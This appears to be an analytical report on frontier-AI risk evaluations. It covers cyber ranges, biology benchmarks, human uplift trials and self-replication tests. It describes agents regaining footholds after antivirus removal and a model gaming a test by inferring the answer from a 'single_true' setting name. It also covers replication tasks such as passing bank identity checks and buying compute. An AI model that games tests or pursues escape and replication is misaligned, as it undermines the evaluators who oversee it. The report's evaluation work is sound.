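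AgentCyberRange does include some active defence. Several of its networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake machines meant to attract intruders. In some, an AI agent plays the defender and reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. When the antivirus software deleted malicious files that the attacking agents had planted, they could alter the files and quickly regain their foothold. But they kept triggering the honeypots and left warnings in the logs. In one defended network with three segments, GPT-5.5 took over three machines in turn, then failed to find the credentials for the last part of the route.

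Liu and colleagues show that agents can make progress against some defences, but their scores do not isolate how much the defences reduce the agents' progress. The networks also differ in size, layout and the techniques they require. To measure the effect of defence, a tester would run the same agent on the same network with the defenders switched on and off. The score would also need to record when the defenders first noticed the agent and how far it had got by then, because an agent that controls 25 machines when it is noticed is a different problem from one noticed as it enters the network, even if both eventually fail.

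### Early warning, and its limits

Partial credit is most useful before any agent can finish the whole attack. No model before Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, so a score that counted only full completion would have been zero for every earlier model. The average number of steps completed still differed between models, and it kept rising as AISI allowed more tokens. A government that waited for the first complete attack before preparing would have ignored that information.

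However, the warning did not show when a model would finish the whole attack. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and nothing in that average indicated that the next model AISI reported on would finish three runs in ten. The steps differ in difficulty. One may take an expert ten minutes and another several hours, so an average that counts them equally can rise steadily and then either stall for a year or jump to the final step.

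AISI also tracks trends on isolated cyber tasks, measuring each task's length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the tasks could hardly measure their ability. The six longest tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

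Yet these models finished The Last Ones in only 6 and 3 of their 10 runs. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete that range, so its length may explain part of the difference. A model could still score perfectly on the separate tasks and fail most attempts at the whole attack.

A small difference on separate tasks can also accompany a large difference on the whole attack. In Irregular's single-skill tests of network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, yet only Astra could solve Zero Energy. If an attack had thirty independent steps, an agent that passed each step 94% of the time would complete it 16% of the time, while one that never failed a step would always complete it. Zero Energy is not made of Irregular's tasks, so this calculation does not explain the result. But it shows that stage scores near the top of their scale become uninformative just as complete attacks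 become likely, and that testers should then switch to whole attacks or harder stages.

Stage records still help diagnose failures after agents begin to complete attacks. If nearly all of an agent's failures occur while it is breaking in, a company that relies on those failures for protection needs to worry about stolen logins, which would let an attacker skip that stage. If the agent gets in but fails to use the passwords it finds, a stolen login helps the attacker much less. The average number of steps completed could be the same in both cases. Readers can tell them apart if the tester publishes the starting conditions, the number of complete attacks, and the number of runs that reached and passed each stage.

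## Question sets that test single stages of a biological threat

Developers test knowledge, planning, troubleshooting and design separately because carrying out every stage of a biological threat would be illegal, and even harmless laboratory work is slow and costly. They therefore can't check stage scores against complete runs, as cyber testers can on a simulated network. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, says that each of its tests aims to measure one specific capability.

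For its 2024 tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It wrote long-form questions on every stage with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. A question about a late stage assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so the model starts from a prepared state that the question describes in words. Current models score so close to the maximum on these questions that the results no longer distinguish between them.

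### What the questions already contain

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images. Each describes a laboratory situation in detail, then lists four to ten statements. A model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

The question starts from a working laboratory, a chosen method and an experiment that someone competent has already run and recorded. It also lists the right answer among wrong ones. A person working in a laboratory would have to work out which details matter before asking for help.

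LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. The question writers put a glaring error into a published protocol, describe the failed result and ask for the fix. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice answers from 108 of these questions, which makes them harder and more realistic. For its own TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists write up 52 protocols they had used themselves, altering any that came from publications, and then add subtler mistakes. A model can't have memorised those protocols, but each question still gives it the step-by-step procedure that went wrong and describes the failure. In a real laboratory, several things may be wrong at once, and the cause may not be in the written protocol.

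Anthropic's long-form virology tasks demand more planning. An agent has to design, in writing, a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic reports an "end-to-end score" for each task, which covers the whole written design. Nobody carries out the design, and the tester chooses the objective beforehand.

In agentic design tasks, the model does some of the work itself. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three tasks that involve designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot, and its ABLE test has nine tasks that use specialised biological AI tools. The tester chooses the problem and provides the software. The agent's result stays on the computer, and it usually doesn't show whether the design would work in a living organism. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test about getting designs past the screening of DNA orders, partly because the test's automatic grader can reject a workable design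 and pass one that would not function.

A design task can also accidentally reveal part of its answer. In one task that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and was not told how many would. A setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name, and some interim versions of the model inferred from it that exactly one protein would bind.

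### September's scores beside the experts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 came out two days apart in September 2026. Both companies have since released newer models.

| Test | Expert score or developer's mark | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with refusals counted as correct | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% (mean), 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 56% | 63% | 58% |
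| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% (80th percentile) | 41% | 45% | – |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% (80th percentile) | 48% | 63% | – |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63% | 90% | – |
| Long-form virology tasks | 80% (Anthropic's mark, not an expert score) | – | – | 81% and 87% |

The VCT's scoring rule makes the gap between models and experts look wider than it is. Suppose every question had six statements and the answerer judged each one independently. Someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get all six right on about 22% of the questions, which matches the experts' score. Judging 91% correctly would be enough to match Mythos 5.1's score of 58%. The model would still make less than half as many errors as the experts, so its lead is real.

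The expert scores are rough because experts often answer only the questions in their own field, and because OpenAI's baselines for the two protocol tests come from 19 and 12 people. On World Class Biology, a SecureBio test of very rare knowledge, the only expert to outscore GPT-5.5 had answered two questions. But a larger panel would probably not put experts back ahead on the VCT, since GPT-5.5 beat every expert who took it.

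Astra's one score below the mark is hard to interpret. The model did worse on glaring errors in published protocols than on subtler errors in unpublished ones, the reverse of what one would expect. Strict marking could be the reason, though OpenAI doesn't explain the result. The miss may also matter less than the passes. *AI and biological risk* reports that the research group Epoch AI thinks LAB-Bench reveals much less about real risk than the VCT, which tests practical knowledge that people usually learn by doing the work.

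Whether Astra outscores the experts on the 60 multiple-choice questions depends on how refusals are scored. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. OpenAI's adjusted score also counts 16 refusals or evasive answers as correct, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio usually excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, if none of the 16 had earned credit. Astra is above the experts' 80% under both methods, but its raw score is well below it.

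Counting every refusal as a success can overstate a model's ability, so it suits a rule-out claim but not a rule-in claim. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because the questions a cautious model agrees to answer may be unusual. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, so its high score on the rest is weak evidence of how it would do on the whole test. Anthropic largely avoids this problem by taking several of its scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse.

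Scores also depend on the version of a test and how it is set up. After Anthropic updated its set-up for the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. SecureBio's newer edition of the test has 279 questions, of which only 107 can be answered without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A score on those 107 is not comparable with the scores in the table.

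### How OpenAI and Anthropic turn scores into a verdict

OpenAI places a model at its "High" level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It believes practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it looks at the first four tests in the table. Astra passed three, but OpenAI thinks two of those may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution and says laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. The scores are therefore enough for stronger safeguards but don't prove that a novice would succeed.

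The higher "Critical" level concerns models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without people. OpenAI tested for this with four prediction tasks based on biological data. Astra failed all four, so OpenAI concluded that the model is not Critical.

Here OpenAI relies on the model's failures, which can support the conclusion only if an attacker would need the tested skill. The tasks are stand-ins for that skill. One involves a well-studied human protein, and another involves viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI set the marks after internal discussion and advice from outside experts, and says they were difficult to set for three of the four. It also describes its evaluation results in general as a lower bound on what the model can do.

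Even with data and tools, Astra fell well short of the mark on two tasks. Its best scores were 0.40 against a mark of 0.60 on the human protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 on a task about how viruses enter cells. It came closest on predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 on that task, so Astra, the newer model, was no closer.

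Anthropic uses a related task, also from Dyno Therapeutics, and Mythos 5.1 passed it. The starting conditions and pass marks explain much of why the verdicts differ. OpenAI gives the model 5,000 labelled examples and web access, and requires a score chosen with expert advice. Anthropic provides neither in the condition that counts, but the model only has to beat a simple use of a freely available protein model. Astra also beat a baseline of this kind in OpenAI's version, by 0.528 to 0.288. OpenAI and Anthropic score the task differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the same performance could fail one standard and pass the other.

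A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold, if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. In another Dyno task, designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 outperformed at least three quarters of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic still concluded that the model does not cross CB-2. It considers the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relies on the judgment of experts who worked with the model to make the final decision.

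Those experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, accepted whatever framing the user gave it, and presented guesses as firm figures. A well-framed question with a fixed answer would hardly detect these failings, so relying on experts makes sense. The biologists gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. But the evidence is thin. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. The experts also used an earlier version, whose weaknesses Anthropic suspects were somewhat worse than those of the released model.

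Anthropic's CB-2 threshold changed between April and September 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes the April version, which covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams, though Anthropic said that a literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this much less clear than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The April wording, read literally, seems to cover such a model. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for novel weapons, and by September a model had to be able to replace scarce experts to meet the standard. A model can help a team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist, so "not CB-2" was less reassuring in September than it would have been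 in April.

### The stage that limits the whole

Neither company's scores can be combined into a probability of completing the whole chain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists six stages, the main barrier at each, and the tests that might measure them.

| Stage | Main barrier | Tests the paper assigns to it, apart from trials with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Information | Long-form questions, now too easy; ProtocolQA in part |
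| Acquisition | Physical access and screening | OpenAI's agentic tool tests, with unpublished methods; ProtocolQA in part |
| Enhancement | Hands-on knowledge | VCT, sequence design, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench in part |
| Formulation | Hands-on knowledge | TroubleshootingBench in part |
| Delivery | Physical and operational | None |
| Evasion | Institutional | None |

Some of the placements are debatable. The VCT, for example, covers general virology methods, so it could be relevant to more than one stage. Even so, most of the tests are about the early stages, and none is specifically about delivery.

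The paper argues that the stage most likely to fail limits the chance of completing the whole chain. If the physical stages almost always fail, the full chain remains unlikely even when a model makes planning easy. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 20% chance of getting the planning and design right without AI and an 80% chance with it, and that all the remaining work succeeds 1% of the time. AI would raise the overall chance from 0.2% to 0.8%, and even perfect planning could not raise it above 1%.

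The overall chance is still small, but it has quadrupled. The paper nevertheless argues that gains at the information stages could leave the overall chance unchanged, and proposes a threshold that counts only gains at acquisition, formulation and delivery. That argument holds only if the group would almost certainly have passed the early stages anyway. Otherwise, if the chances at the later stages are fixed, a gain at an early stage raises the overall chance by the same factor, however hard the later stages are. This matters because the paper's proposal measures uplift as a ratio, such as a doubling. Low chances at the later stages are a good reason to expect few successes, but they don't show that AI makes no difference.

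The ceiling may also be higher than it looks. According to the paper, there may be several routes through acquisition and through delivery, so treating each stage as a single route underestimates the overall chance of success. If a stage had three independent routes that each worked 10% of the time, a group able to try all three would pass it about 27% of the time. A team with the skill for one hands-on stage is also more likely to have the skill for the next.

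The physical barriers can also fall, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are turning some practical problems into ones that software can help with. The paper therefore sensibly treats the binding-stage argument as an assumption that needs repeated checking. But the stages that most need checking have the fewest tests, and with almost no modern attacks to learn from, estimates for those stages rest on expert judgement.

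### Do the tests overstate the risk or understate it?

Critics object that a model can answer questions about laboratory work without enabling anyone to do it. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* summarises their argument that benchmarks miss the obstacles attackers face, so only studies of people in real laboratories would be convincing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly calls for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm, and for tests closer to real conditions. Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), examines the developers' tests. It argues that public benchmarks quickly become too easy, that their implications for real risk are uncertain, and that existing evaluations do not fully answer the strongest sceptics.

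Anthropic's testing supports part of this criticism. Anthropic asked staff who had scientific training but were not weapons specialists to work with Mythos 5.1, and they needed their expertise to frame questions that drew out useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. A virologist has already framed each VCT question, so a novice who could not have written it may get much less from the same model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also reports that models show large gains on information questions, but it calls their measured uplift across the whole chain low and uncertain. Trials with people are the direct way to measure how much a user gains in practice.

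SecureBio agrees that such trials would be the strongest evidence, but argues that question sets are still useful as weaker evidence because they are quick enough to run on every new model. A model that could not answer troubleshooting questions would be unlikely to fix a failing experiment, so low scores were once somewhat reassuring, but current models no longer score low.

The tests also leave out advantages that real attackers may have. Someone in a laboratory can spend months trying a model's suggestions, reporting the results and asking again. They can consult a colleague, or use a second model when the first refuses. The VCT gives no credit for an answer with one wrong statement out of six, but a skilled user might need only one of the true ones. Refusals can also contain help. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a design task and then provided a partial or complete solution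 while discussing an alternative.

Extra attempts help users who can test a model's suggestions more than users who can't. If a model's first suggestion is right half the time, a user who can test suggestions in a laboratory will often find a correct one within a few tries. A user who botches the test learns nothing from it and may discard the right answer. The question sets are therefore most likely to overstate the danger from a novice working alone and to understate it for a trained group with a laboratory. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. For people like that, it may be fair for a test to assume a working laboratory as a starting condition.

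Testers could measure how much the framing raises scores by borrowing the design of BountyBench, which gave agents the same software flaws with increasing amounts of information. They could present a harmless troubleshooting case first as a raw laboratory notebook, then with the failed step identified, and finally with a list of possible explanations. If a model's score barely changed, the virologist's framing would have contributed little to the result. A steep rise would mean that much of the VCT score depends on help that a novice does not have.

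## Trials with human participants

An uplift trial measures what a person can do with a model's help. Researchers recruit people, assign them at random to work with or without AI, and compare the two groups. Random assignment balances skill and motivation between the groups on average, so if the trial is large enough, researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. The group without AI, which usually has internet access, shows what people can already do.

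These trials have starting conditions too. The researchers decide who takes part, what training and materials they get, how long they can work, and which stages of the chain they attempt. These choices can bias the conclusions even though both groups work under the same conditions. If everyone gets a working laboratory, the trial can't detect any help the AI would have given with setting one up. If a task is so hard that almost nobody finishes it, completion rates may barely differ between the groups even if AI helps people get further.

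### Written plans

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered one written question on each of five stages, from ideation to release. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each question concerned a different biological agent, so that the answers would not form a usable plan. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that no participant attempted all five stages for the same agent.

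GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard one, so the trial can't show whether expertise or the lack of refusals explains the experts' larger gain. OpenAI also warned that the usual statistical tests mainly limit false alarms, although missing a real danger could do much more harm.

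RAND, an American research organisation, gave teams far more time. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 main teams of three people who played attackers in four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours per member. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from summer 2023.

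Experts scored the biology and the operations of each plan from 1 to 9. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which gives a plan that is weak in one half a lower score than an ordinary average would. One plan scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37 instead of 2.88. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52, a difference well within random variation. None of the plans was good enough to support an effective attack.

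The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its access to AI. RAND added three teams to one scenario and gave each access to a language model. Two teams knew little about biology or language models, and they averaged 1.69. The third was made up of expert users of language models and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. RAND credits that team's careful reading of the scientific literature, not its skill with the model. Its score is somewhat inflated because it skipped the formal review, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. But with only 12 main teams, differences between people could easily have hidden a real effect of AI. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the result is weak evidence about what attackers could do with a model that didn't refuse.

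The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Groups this small give only a rough estimate of how much Claude helped. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that, after this trial and other tests, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help to require stronger safeguards, and it released the model with them.

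In April 2026, Anthropic reported two more planning trials, both with Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, a summary of the results, states that protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed.

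Although a single critical failure could ruin the project, an average of 4.3 per plan is only partly reassuring, because a modest drop in the average can greatly increase the chance that a plan has none. If failures occurred independently and at random, about 0.14% of plans would have none when the average was 6.6, compared with 1.4% when it was 4.3. These percentages are only illustrative, because in practice some people probably make many failures and others few. Anthropic could publish the number of failures in each plan, which would show how close the best plans came to having none.

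AI also helps novices a great deal with questions they can answer at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' average of 22%.

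### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Most earlier trials of practical laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research organisation Active Site. CSIS contrasted this trial with a study of written protocols. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

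Using harmless materials, the participants attempted five tasks that represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Some conditions helped the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and as many attempts as time allowed. Other conditions hindered them. They received no training in laboratory techniques, had to pick the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could not ask other people for help or study the tasks between sessions.

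The three core tasks did not form an end-to-end test, because the researchers supplied the DNA for making the virus instead of having participants use the DNA from an earlier task. Participants did have to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. The main measure is therefore how often the same person passed all three stages, some of which started from a prepared state. It does not account for the problems that a poor result at one stage would cause later.

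| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Only the result in the last row is significant, and it excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Excluding them weakens the protection random assignment gives against differences between the groups, though both groups lost almost the same number of people. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. None of the other individual tasks showed a significant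 difference in success.

### How the parts can improve without the whole

Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task come in order, and a group that gets more people started may keep its lead through the later steps without any further help from AI. A statistical model that accounts for the order gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

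The one exception was the final step of assembling DNA, which is one of the three core tasks. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. AI seems to have helped people start the task, but most of them still couldn't finish it.

Suppose that, of 100 people without AI, 50 reach the last stage of a project and 5 finish it. With AI, 70 reach the last stage, but the extra 20 would otherwise have dropped out earlier, and each has only a 2.5% chance of finishing. The number who reach the last stage rises by 40%, while the expected number who finish rises by only 10%, from 5 to 5.5. The pass rate at the last stage falls from 10% to about 8% because less able people now reach it.

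Chance is another possible explanation, because so few people completed the core tasks. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. They got these figures by combining pass rates from pilot simulations, assuming that people who succeeded at growing cells would also tend to succeed at producing the virus. Treating the three tasks as independent would have given 13% and 31%. Outside experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which were also far too high.

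The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Twice as many completions, ten, would not have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, here a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. To have a 90% chance, it would have needed roughly 430 people in each group.

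When a trial is used to rule out an effect, the upper end of the interval is more important than the P value. The interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. It is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not make novices ten times as likely to complete these tasks, but not that they made no difference.

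Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, using a model they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). A gain of that size at each of three successive stages would nearly triple the chance of passing all three. But the same model gives a gain of only 1.32 times (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks together, so there is no sign that the gains compounded.

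### From a chatbot to an agent

RAND found a similar pattern in a cyber trial that AISI commissioned. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants, from novices to people with technical training, attempted three simulated attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

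AI generally made no significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, so a small benefit could not have shown up in their completion rates. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage. Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half encountered them, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

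RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, whereas the people in the original trial had eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process got stuck.

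The two studies divided the work between person and model differently. In the trial, the person carried out the attack and the chatbot gave advice. The person had to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer, type the commands and decide when to give up. In the retest, the agent did nearly all of this, and the person only had to start it and keep it running. A model's skill at the later stages of an attack is of little use to someone who can't get through the earlier ones, but an agent that finishes one stage can go straight on to the next.

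The models had also improved, so the retest doesn't show how much of the change came from the new division of labour. RAND could separate the two causes by giving novices the newer model as a chatbot and running the older model as an agent. It could also have novices install Claude Code, write the instructions and deal with any refusals. Sperisen and colleagues assume that users can install the software, but acknowledge that some non-technical people may find this daunting.

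The retest also had an accidental problem with its starting conditions. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, so that run took less time and money than an attack from scratch would have. The same thing could happen in real life if a company had not fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion, but a fair comparison with the human participants requires a fresh target for every run.

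Even with these reservations, the original trial doesn't justify ruling out the capability. An attacker can use the agent instead of the chatbot, and the agent solved the challenges that nearly everyone had failed. There is good evidence that novices can now attack weakly protected systems, if those systems resemble RAND's targets, which had no active defenders.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in NeuroGrid, a hacking competition, 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams. But teams chose whether to use agents, and those that did may have been more skilled or committed to begin with, so the gap does not measure uplift.

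In biology, a language model can't do the whole job, because someone or something has to do the physical work. But the 2025 chatbots had particular trouble choosing DNA sequences and materials, which an agent can do at a computer. Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised systems make far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences. Repeating the Active Site trial with current agents could remove that obstacle and show whether the practical work still stops most novices, which can't be determined from the 2025 result.

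### Who and what the trials leave out

Novices are a natural choice for a trial because they are easy to recruit and have the most to learn, but they may also be the least able to use what a model tells them. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants often lacked the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. The group with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist might get much more from the same models, and starts much closer to being able to cause harm.

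One of the researchers who ran the Active Site trial stresses that the trial directly addressed only whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do (METR, 2026). Trials with teams of experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work would need stricter oversight. The evidence about the most capable attackers therefore still consists mostly of written plans and expert opinion.

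Because the laboratory is already equipped, participants don't have to acquire equipment and materials, which makes the tasks easier for both groups to complete. This could lead the trial to understate or overstate uplift. If AI would have helped people acquire what they needed, the trial understates uplift. If AI would have made no difference at that stage, including the stage could lower both groups' completion rates without changing the ratio between them. If nobody could have acquired the materials, neither group would have succeeded and there would have been no uplift. A claim about a novice at home therefore also needs evidence on acquisition.

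The rules on time and outside help probably make the participants less capable than determined attackers. Attackers might also learn to use the models better, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the result.

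Uplift in a trial also doesn't imply an equal increase in the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in likelihood. This is a judgement, but a smaller factor makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk.

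Trials also go out of date quickly. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The models it tested are now more than a year old. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster question sets are still useful for assessing risk. Between trials, a developer would release models based on results from those question sets, and tighten the safeguards if a trial found more uplift than expected. METR accepts that this won't work for releases that can't be reversed, such as making a model's weights public. Those releases would need a trial first.

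## Autonomy tests that supply the resources and the goal

In a human trial, a person has the goal, uses equipment that someone else paid for, and decides when to give up. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would have no such person. Tests for this focus on self-replication, in which a system makes a working copy of itself on another machine, and resource acquisition, in which it gets the money and computers to keep running. Researchers usually tell the system to do these things and give it part of what it needs, so "self-replication" can mean anything from copying files between two laboratory machines to breaking into a stranger's server and starting a copy there.

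### Tasks without an order

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes an early set of tests from METR, then called ARC Evals. It uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to get resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar problems. The researchers built four simple agents and tested them on 12 tasks. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) lists the tasks, which included finding information on Wikipedia, counting the dogs in a picture, creating a Bitcoin wallet, setting up a language model and carrying out a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

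According to the survey, METR's researchers argued that an agent would have to manage almost all 12 tasks to be capable of replicating and adapting. But an agent could fail some of the tasks and still spread, so failing several of them is not necessarily reassuring. The tasks are better understood as a sample of the difficulties an agent might meet than as stages of one chain. For example, an agent that has already rented a server has no need to count dogs. Multiplying the success rates would therefore be meaningless.

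Despite the failures, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their tests could not rule out the capability in the next generation of models unless someone also tested those models part-way through training. They also expected that further training of the existing models could produce much better agents, even if nobody was aiming at replication.

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, comes closer to testing a chain of steps. Its 20 evaluations cover four things a replicating system would have to do: obtain its weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machines, and persist there. In one task, the agent has to pass the identity checks that banks and payment firms require, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

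The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at getting money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and to keep their access, so the 60% average is weak evidence that they could complete the whole chain.

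Another RepliBench figure is less impressive than it sounds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. That score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, an agent needs only a 7% success rate per attempt to reach 50%. Ten attempts may be a fair allowance for setting up a rented server, where a mistake costs a few dollars, but a bank may not allow a tenth application from someone it has already rejected several times.

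In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute judged that AI systems were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. They would have to complete the stages of replication in sequence without anyone noticing, and the test tasks were simplified versions of the real ones.

### Copies made on request

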